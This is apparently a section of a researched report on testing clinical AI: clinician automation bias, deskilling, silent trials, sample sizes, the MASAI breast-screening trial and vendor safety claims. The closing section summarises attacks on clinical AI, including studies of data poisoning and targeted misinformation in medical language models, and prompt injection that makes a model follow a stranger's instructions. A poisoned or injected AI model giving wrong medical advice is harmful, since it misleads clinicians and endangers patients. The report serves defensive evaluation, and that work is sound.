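Two smaller imaging studies did include readings without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers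 called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

Language models can also mislead doctors, even those trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors received the model's own recommendations and scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%.

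Every group in the trial received both advice and training. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of doctors using AI, Sánchez (2026) therefore concludes that the training did not prevent the bias but may have reduced it.

A warning on each case may help more. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models had a good chance of detecting them. If all the models make the same error, the light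 could be green for a wrong answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. The doctors answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical literature, and could change their own. Any errors in CORA's answers were the model's own. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and made 23 new ones.

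The citations, which should have helped doctors to check CORA, also made its mistakes more convincing. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Similarly, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026).

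| Study | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammogram categories | 80–82% | 20–46%, depending on experience | Not measured |
| Eye-tracking study in AuntMinnie, cancers the AI missed | Not applicable | 39% | 71% |
| Trial in Pakistan, written cases | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases | Not measured |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions (calculated from their counts) | 90% | 34% | 73% on questions CORA got right, 52% on those it got wrong |

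There is less evidence from real care, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

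Clinicians also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A second clinician who sees the first one's conclusion before forming a view may therefore also be a weak check.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians can also trust a system too little. Alert fatigue occurs when staff receive so many false alarms that they respond slowly or stop responding. The number of alerts they must read to find one true case is 1 divided by the positive predictive value.

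The first Epic sepsis model at Michigan had a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff had to read about 8 alerts to find one true case. If each alert takes five minutes to assess, that is about 40 minutes per true case. To find one patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, staff would have to read 38 alerts, which takes over three hours. A nurse who read 20 alerts would have about a 59% chance of finding no such patient, and could reasonably conclude that the alerts are useless. If staff then ignored half of all alerts at random, the share of sepsis cases they noticed through alerts would fall from 33% to about 17%.

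As software becomes more accurate, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors. If an AI scribe makes one serious error in every 1,000 notes and a doctor signs 25 notes a day, the doctor will encounter a serious error about once every 40 working days. The British regulator's AI Airlock programme has found that scrutiny weakens with familiarity, so the doctor may be reading less carefully by the time an error appears.

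### Loss of skill

Clinicians who come to rely on software may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector was on for some days and off for others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the detector's introduction, the detection rate was 28.4% in 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, it fell to 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The fall remained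 after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Statistical adjustment can't rule out either possibility, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

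The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was offsetting part of a decline it had caused. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both rates. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with similar centres that did not use AI in the same months, or a randomised trial in which doctors switch between periods with and without it.

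Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, raises this possibility, asking whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for several weeks, because old habits might return quickly, whereas a lost skill would probably need retraining.

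A longer study, by contrast, found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed one Japanese centre for three years. A published reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors in the study found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group without AI, and suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The two groups were well matched on recorded characteristics, but the study was not randomised. Doctors seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so an unrecorded difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

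### When the pair does better than either alone

A clinician who beats the software on some cases can still make its overall results worse. Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, r the clinician's accuracy after right advice, and w the clinician's accuracy after wrong advice:

accuracy of the pair = a × r + (1 − a) × w

The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions (a), and that the doctors answered correctly in 89.6% of the decisions where it was right (r) and 33.7% of those where it was wrong (w). The doctors' overall accuracy was therefore 82.6%, lower than CORA's alone, because they answered correctly in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong but incorrectly in 67 where it was right. As software improves, the clinician has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to change to wrong ones. If the software were right 98% of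 the time, a doctor who turned 3% of its right answers into wrong ones would lower overall accuracy even if they caught every error. Such a doctor could still make care safer if the errors they caught were much more dangerous than the ones they introduced.

Trials of diagnosis from written cases show a similar pattern. Sánchez describes a trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* cites two later randomised trials in which AI improved doctors' scores, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Written cases favour the software, however, because they already contain the facts. In practice, it depends on people to supply them, as the Oxford study of the public showed.

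The clearest successes are in finding abnormalities. In a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, which Sánchez also describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software can't steer the camera or remove a growth, so the clinician and software together necessarily outperform the software alone.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of the Swedish MASAI breast-screening trial, which randomised 105,934 women. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination. Sensitivity was 80.5%, against 73.8% when two radiologists read every examination without AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists alone, but the trial had no AI-only group,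 so it can't show whether they also did better than the AI alone.

Sánchez suggests that these tasks suit a doctor working with software because the software marks a particular place, which the doctor can check by looking. To check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly, and the mammography experiments show that easy checking does not prevent automation bias. MASAI may have succeeded partly because its software was wrong much less often than the simulated system in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and because two radiologists still read the examinations the software rated riskiest.

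### Testing the clinician and the system together

Testing the software alone gives only the value of a. To estimate r and w, an evaluator has to watch clinicians use the software on a set of cases that includes some it gets wrong, and compare their decisions with those they make unaided.

The evaluator should count corrected errors and new errors separately, because average accuracy can improve even when clinicians make new errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. With AI support, they corrected 384 errors and introduced 46. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's correct first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so counting only the cases in which clinicians deferred to the AI would have missed most of the new errors. The evaluator should also rate the severity of each error, because missing one cancer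 can do more harm than correcting many misdiagnosed rashes prevents.

It also matters whether doctors answer before or after they see the system's output. Chanda and colleagues made doctors commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, which may have protected them from its mistakes. If a hospital's software will show its answer first, it should be tested that way.

Testing the software alone also can't show how long clinicians take when they use it. *AI Consilium* notes that in a trial of patient management, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Faster work is harder to interpret. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that average reading times fell during Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, which could reflect practice, growing trust or fatigue. An evaluator can distinguish these causes only by checking whether the faster readers also missed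 more of the software's errors.

All of these measurements can change after months of use, and experience may not correct misplaced trust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The doctors saw results showing that both groups responded equally, but struggled to learn from them. According to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), a British commission has recommended that the MHRA advise makers on how to account for human factors, meaning how people work with a device, when designing and testing it.

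A hospital could test the same clinicians before launch and again six months later, with and without the software, using new cases of similar difficulty each time. A comparison group that had not used the software would take the same tests. If both groups got worse, the cases or the workload would probably be the cause. If only the users got worse on the tests without the software, they may have lost skill or changed their habits. If they did as well as before on those tests but accepted more of the software's errors, the hospital would need to change how clinicians review its output.

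## What should be tested before a system affects patients, and on how many cases?

A clinical AI system should go through five stages of testing: bench tests, external validation on past records, a silent trial, a short period of supervised use, and a controlled trial. The later stages generally cost more, and patients bear some of the risk in the last two. The number of cases needed depends on what the maker wants to claim. For example, to claim that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without a serious error.

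### The five stages

| Stage | Question | Failure the other stages tend to miss | Main cost | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench tests | Does the software cope with the inputs it will get, including faulty ones? | Rare faults that testers can create on purpose | Engineers' time | An unfixed fault that could cause serious harm |
| External validation | Does the finished model work on other hospitals' past patients? | Dependence on the hospital that supplied the training data | Access to records and checking of diagnoses | Any site falls below the minimum in the intended purpose |
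| Silent trial | Does it work here, on live data? | Late, missing or altered inputs; too many alerts | Months of data collection, with no benefit to patients yet | The system fails a rule set in advance |
| Supervised use | What do people do with the output? | Misread, ignored or misdirected output | A second person's time; some risk to patients | A serious error gets past the supervisor, or nearly does |
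| Controlled trial | Are patients better off than under existing care? | An accurate, well-liked system that does not help | Large numbers of patients, often years | Results cross a safety limit set in advance |

Bench tests can include faults that a clinic might not see for months. *RAISE*, a plan for the safe use of AI in radiology (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), mentions high-resolution images that exhaust the computer's memory and scans in a format the software can't read. It recommends repeating the software tests in each hospital, under heavy load, because a product that ran well on the maker's computers may fail on the hospital's. The robustness checks described earlier belong at this stage or the next, and security testing should start at this one.

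External validation is the easiest way to test a model in many hospitals at once, but past records are tidier than live ones. A blood result that reached the ward three hours late looks the same in an archive as one that arrived on time, unless the archive recorded both when the result was due and when it arrived. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what else a silent trial can check, including whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

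*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries, reports that the choice between multicentre and local evaluation was one of the contentious points among them. The best choice probably differs for makers and hospitals. A maker that sells to 200 hospitals has to know how much performance varies between them, whereas a hospital needs to know how well the system will work on its own wards.

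In supervised use, a few trained clinicians act on the output while someone else checks their decisions. The University of York's guidance on the infusion pump recommends introducing such a system gradually, in low-risk areas. This stage involves too few patients to rule out rare harm. If 200 patients pass through it without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be 1.5%. It is useful for finding practical problems, such as nurses silencing the alert or the alert going to a doctor who is in theatre.

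Supervised use matters more for agents that talk to patients, because a silent trial can only partly test them. Software can draft a reply to a recorded call, but nobody knows how the patient would have responded. Live calls test the agent more fully, with a nurse listening who can take over.

A controlled trial compares patients treated with the system to patients treated without it. ITU asks for a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint, which for most hospitals means current care and an outcome that patients would notice. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, reviewed 86 published trials and found that 81% reported positive results on their main outcome. Systems that reach a trial have often passed earlier tests, which would explain some of this, but teams may also be slower to publish failures.

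Many products reach the market without completing all five stages. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the best published evidence for products that read images of the eye. LumineticsCore had a randomised trial, SELENA+ and Medios AI had reached a silent trial, and MONA DR had only retrospective studies. The review found no published evidence for DeepDee. Lower-risk tools can reasonably stop at an earlier stage, and how much evidence the law should require is a separate dispute.

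### How to run a silent trial

Suppose a hospital wants to test a sepsis alert. It connects the software to the live feed that the wards will use, so that late and missing results affect it as they would in practice. It then locks the model and the alert threshold. If the maker updates the model halfway through, the earlier patients no longer count towards the result, because the hospital tested a different product on them.

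The software saves every score, with the time, in a file that ward staff can't open. After the patients have gone home, reviewers who haven't seen the scores decide who had sepsis and when it began, using a definition the hospital chose beforehand. An analyst then compares the scores with the reviewers' decisions, including patients the software didn't score.

The hospital also writes down its rule for going live before anyone sees the results. It might require that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity be above 60%, that at least one alert in five be correct, and that 99% of eligible patients get a score within 15 minutes of their blood results. Without a rule set in advance, a team that wants the alert can usually find a threshold or definition that lets it pass. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 depending on the definition of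 sepsis.

The plan should also cover whether researchers call the ward when they notice that the software has flagged a dangerously ill patient whom the ward staff have overlooked. Most people would want the researchers to call, but each call changes an outcome that the trial measures, so the analyst needs a record of it.

Before a system moves to the next stage, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires the team to check for bias across patient groups and to document stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants.

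Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the trial avoids the feedback that can make correct warnings look false, but it also can't measure any benefit. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use cannot directly establish whether software reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

### A silent trial of kidney scans

Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine doesn't drain properly. Most recover without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery, and identifying them can involve repeated scans and invasive tests. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that predicts obstruction from ultrasound images. The team trained and tested it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. On a random fifth of the scans, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity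 of 69%.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients' scans and hid its predictions from the clinical team. On 523 scans, the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0% because the model flagged every kidney. The team had set the threshold to achieve 90% sensitivity, so the model would have passed if sensitivity had been the only criterion for going live.

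The researchers considered three possible explanations for the model's low AUROC on the new patients. These patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61, the split between left and right obstructed kidneys was different, and the images were PNG files, whereas the training images were JPEGs. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised it to 0.84 without any retraining.

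The random test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same set of files as the training images. A doctor probably wouldn't have thought of it either, because the file format has no medical meaning.

The team had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so they could no longer test it fairly on the same patients. They retrained it on all the data collected so far and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The version that used only images had an AUROC of 0.92. The version that also used age and side had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. At that specificity, this version would still flag nearly half of the scans without an obstruction.

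Kwong and colleagues concluded that the model was safe for every subgroup because its sensitivity was above 90% in each. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, with a reported confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but only six of the girls' scans showed an obstruction. Detecting all six is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. Kwong and colleagues also state that specificity was above 50% in all subgroups, but the figure in their table for patients with swelling on the left is 48%.

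Few silent trials are available for comparison. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, describe them as under-used, and launched an international group to write guidance on running them. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for peer-reviewed evidence on clinical AI after development and found 18 eligible studies. Silent trials made up one of the five groups of studies. They call evidence from this phase "conceptually unsettled". Hospitals may well run many silent trials without publishing them, and the review did not systematically search reports from makers or hospitals.

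### How many cases are enough?

Suppose testers check n cases and find no serious error. The true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because they could have been lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 error-free cases, a maker can claim an error rate below 1 in 100. A claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000. Each error that turns up raises the number:

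| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | About 6,300 |

A good product can easily fail the smallest of these tests. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A maker should therefore plan a larger test and state in advance how many errors it will allow. If the maker tests 3,000 cases, finds an error and then adds cases until the figures look acceptable, the bound will be too optimistic.

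The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, they would need to find none in 6,000 cases to support the same claim.

Estimating sensitivity requires a different formula. To measure a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of patients who have the condition must be about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0009, or 384 patients with the condition. If 7% of admitted patients have sepsis, roughly the rate in the Michigan study, the hospital needs about 5,500 admissions, which would take five and a half months at 1,000 admissions a month. A less sensitive alert takes longer to measure. At a sensitivity of 60%, the formula gives 1,024 patients with sepsis, or about 14,600 admissions.

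Testers can save time by including extra past patients with the condition. This sample can be used to estimate sensitivity if those patients are typical cases, but its positive predictive value will be far too high because the condition is much rarer on the ward.

The acceptance criterion should account for the margin of error. If a hospital requires a measured sensitivity of at least 90%, a system whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% will pass about half the time, and a slightly less sensitive one will pass nearly as often. A safer criterion is that the lower end of the confidence interval must be above 90%. In a test on 384 patients with the condition, the system would then have to detect about 93% of them.

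### Subgroups and open-ended outputs

A test that is large enough overall is usually too small for each group of patients. If one group makes up 10% of the 384 patients with sepsis, it contributes about 38, and the margin of error for the system's sensitivity in that group is nearly 10 percentage points instead of 3. Reducing that margin to 3 points by waiting for more patients to arrive would take about 55,000 admissions. Recruiting extra patients from the smaller group, perhaps from several hospitals, is quicker.

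Small groups can also make a fair system look unfair. Suppose a system has a true sensitivity of 90% in each of ten groups of 38 patients with sepsis. By chance alone, the worst group will typically have a measured sensitivity of about 82%. A poor result in one small group is a reason to collect more data on that group before rejecting the system or dismissing the result.

With open-ended output, such as a clinical note or a conversation, testers must first decide what counts as a case. A scribe can omit an allergy only if the patient mentions one. If an allergy comes up in 1 consultation in 20, 3,000 notes contain only 150 chances to omit one. If the scribe omits none of the 150, the upper bound on its omission rate is 2%. Showing that it omits fewer than 1 in 1,000 allergies would take about 60,000 ordinary notes.

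Allergies are only one of the hazards in the maker's risk file, which may list dozens. To show the same error rate for each of 20 hazards, testers would need 3,000 relevant cases per hazard, or 60,000 in total if no case covers more than one. At five minutes a case, checking them would take 5,000 hours. Makers can write test cases for each hazard, which is far quicker than waiting for real ones, and can use software to find suspicious outputs for people to check. But invented cases may be easier than real ones, and people still need to check a random sample of the outputs that the software passes.

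Running the same cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for new ones. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so repetition does show how consistent a model is. It adds much less information about other patients. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of outputs per case and r is the correlation between outputs for the same case. If testers run 100 cases 30 times each and r is 0.5, the 3,000 outputs are worth only about 194 independent cases. The kidney trial has a milder form of this problem, since its 75 scans with an obstruction in the second trial came from 28 patients.

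These bounds apply only to cases like those in the test. A chatbot that makes no serious error on 3,000 questions from healthy office workers could still be dangerous for patients on dialysis.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial from the previous section, is the most complete published test of a clinical AI system's effect on a screening programme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that needed only one radiologist.

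In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues studied women aged 40 to 80 at four screening sites in south-west Sweden. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, the Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations scored 8 or higher, but radiologists looked at the images without the marks first.

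The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening. This measure is demanding because software cannot improve it just by flagging more harmless abnormalities. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

The researchers set two limits in advance. First, once 80,000 women had enrolled, AI-supported screening had to have detected more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It had detected 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued. This limit was lenient, because a system that missed two-fifths of the cancers found by standard screening could have passed. Second, AI-supported screening was allowed to lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard screening. The researchers accepted this margin because they expected AI to save radiologists' time. They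 calculated that enrolling 100,000 women would give at least an 80% chance of meeting the second limit if the two methods performed equally well.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results for all participants. Gommers and colleagues added the interval cancers a year later. The totals for interval cancers in this table come from their rates:

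| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Its rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20. Even with almost 106,000 women, the precision of this result depends on the 175 who had an interval cancer.

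ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The trial does not establish a reduction, since the interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. It does show that screening with far fewer readings was not much worse by this measure, which is what the researchers set out to test.

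The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so many of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening. Finding them early may have helped those women. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case treatment did only harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. These are the most likely to be harmless, though about half of the 23 were high-grade. One round of screening can't show how many women benefited.

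This also affects the reported rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more slow-growing cancers raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 338 cancers found at screening and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

The results may not apply directly to other programmes. All the readings took place at one centre, on images from one maker's machines, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had over five years' experience in breast imaging. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone. The trial's version of the software was almost five years old when the final results came out in January 2026. A hospital that uses a newer version needs at least a silent trial to show that the newer version assigns risk scores much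 as the trial's version did.

### Safety cases and reporting standards

The results from different stages of testing need to support a single decision. A safety case can bring them together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as that a sepsis alert is acceptably safe for adults on a particular hospital's medical wards. The writers break this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. The silent trial might support the claim that the alert detects enough cases, supervised use might show that nurses respond to it properly, and a drill might show that ward staff can cope when the alert stops working.

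Safety cases also list their assumptions. If the laboratory returned blood results within an hour during the silent trial but later slows down, the hospital can trace which claims are no longer supported. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in England first ran its system silently, then used the findings to choose the system's settings and prepare a safety case under DCB0160, the health service's safety standard for organisations that deploy health software.

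A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. Its writers usually want approval, so they have more reason to look for supporting evidence than for problems. An independent reviewer should try to disprove each claim, starting with the numbers. For example, finding no errors in 300 notes supports a claim of fewer than 1 serious error in 100 notes, but not fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Reviewers can do this only if the published studies contain enough detail. DECIDE-AI is a reporting standard for early, small-scale clinical studies of AI that supports decisions. It covers the setting, the users, how the system fits into their work, how they interact with it and any safety problems. CONSORT-AI is the reporting standard for randomised trials of AI, and it includes the exact software version, how researchers handled poor or missing inputs, and the system's errors. *TRIAGE* also recommends SPIRIT-AI, the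 equivalent for trial protocols, which researchers write before the trial begins. A published protocol lets readers check whether the acceptance criteria changed after the results came in.

Lekadir and colleagues note that reporting standards do not cover how to develop or deploy a system. A team could follow one such standard, CONSORT-AI, in full and still report a trial that was too small or measured the wrong outcome.

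### What half a million test calls can show

Some makers of AI agents now cite very large numbers of simulated conversations as evidence of safety. Hippocratic AI sells Polaris, a group of language models that telephones patients about matters such as medicines, test results and appointments. In the company's own paper, *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues cite more than 500,000 test calls with over 7,000 licensed clinicians and claim a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million real patient calls.

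Test calls on this scale should expose crashes, long silences and common misunderstandings, and clinicians can act out emergencies as often as the company wants. If 1 real call in 200 involved an emergency, testers would need 600,000 real calls to observe 3,000 emergencies. The clinicians could simulate 3,000 emergencies with an average of less than one call each.

By the earlier formula, 500,000 independent calls without a serious error would give an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 1 in 167,000. That would require reviewers to check every call and miss nothing, and all the calls to test the same version of the system, since calls to an older version are weak evidence about its replacement. The calls are also not fully independent. They average about 70 per clinician, and a clinician who acts out chest pain may do it in much the same way each time.

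The larger problem is that clinicians are not typical patients. They know which symptoms matter, and most will describe them clearly even when pretending to be confused. In the Oxford study, real people often left out information that the model needed, and patients simulated by language models did much better. Clinicians are probably more realistic than those simulated patients, but another 500,000 calls would not correct for the medical knowledge they share. The company's records of real calls are better evidence on this point.

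Mukherjee and colleagues report error rates from audits of real calls, including 0.01% for medicines and 0.07% for passing a call to a human. These rates depend on which calls are in the denominator. If 1% of calls need a human and the agent misses 7% of those, its error rate is 7% of the calls that needed a human but 0.07% of all calls. If the 99.9% safety score means that 1 call in 1,000 had a safety problem, 10 million calls would include 10,000 such calls, and their importance would depend on how many of the problems were serious.

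The paper compares Polaris with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the grounds that many voice products use it. GPT-4o had a 10.9% error rate for medicines. A hospital would learn more from comparing Polaris with the nurses who make these calls now. The hospital could randomly assign patients to a call from the agent or from a nurse, then count missed emergencies, medication errors and unplanned admissions over the following month. A few thousand patients might be enough to detect a large difference in admissions, but missed emergencies are much rarer, so detecting a difference in them would require a far larger trial, like MASAI.

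## How can clinical AI be attacked, and what happens to patients when it is?

An attacker can make a clinical AI system give wrong answers, extract patient data from it or stop it working. In experiments, researchers have made models overlook cancers and recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The clearest evidence of harm to real patients comes from ordinary ransomware, which has delayed thousands of appointments and contributed to at least one death.

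| Attack | What it achieves | Possible harm | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data a model learns from or looks up | The same wrong advice to many patients | Comparing answers with trusted medical sources |
| Manipulated input | Makes a model misread an image or record | A missed or invented diagnosis | Comparing the file with the original |
| Prompt injection | Makes a language model follow a stranger's instructions | Wrong advice or, from an agent, wrong actions | Screening documents; reviewing the agent's actions |
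| Data leakage | Gets patient data out of a model or product | Exposure or blackmail | Records of unusual questions and outgoing data |
| Ransomware or outage | Cuts off the system or its inputs | Late or missed treatment | Usually obvious, unless an alert fails silently |

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means corrupting training or reference data so that a model gives wrong outputs. Language models are exposed to it because, as NYU Langone points out, they depend on unverified text from the internet.

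Alber and colleagues (2025) tested how little false information could make a model more harmful. They planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that corrupting 0.001% of the data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning.

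The increase is small. The review calls the attack cheap and technically simple, but the researchers could put the false text straight into the dataset. An outsider would also have to get it past any filtering the developer does.

Alber and colleagues also built a detector that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Harmful answers would probably be rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so a larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

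Attackers can also corrupt a model after its main training. Developers adapt a model by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines what happens when those examples are poisoned. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, planted false medical facts in a model and found that the errors spread to related answers. These attacks require access to the fine-tuning data or the model, which an employee or supplier is more likely to have than a stranger.

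Products that look up guidelines have a similar weakness. Most of the failures in Epstein's Australian test disappeared once the models had the text of the relevant rule. A model that follows a correct rule so readily would probably follow a corrupted one too. A hospital can at least compare its reference documents with the originals, which it can't do with a commercial model's training data.

### Manipulated images

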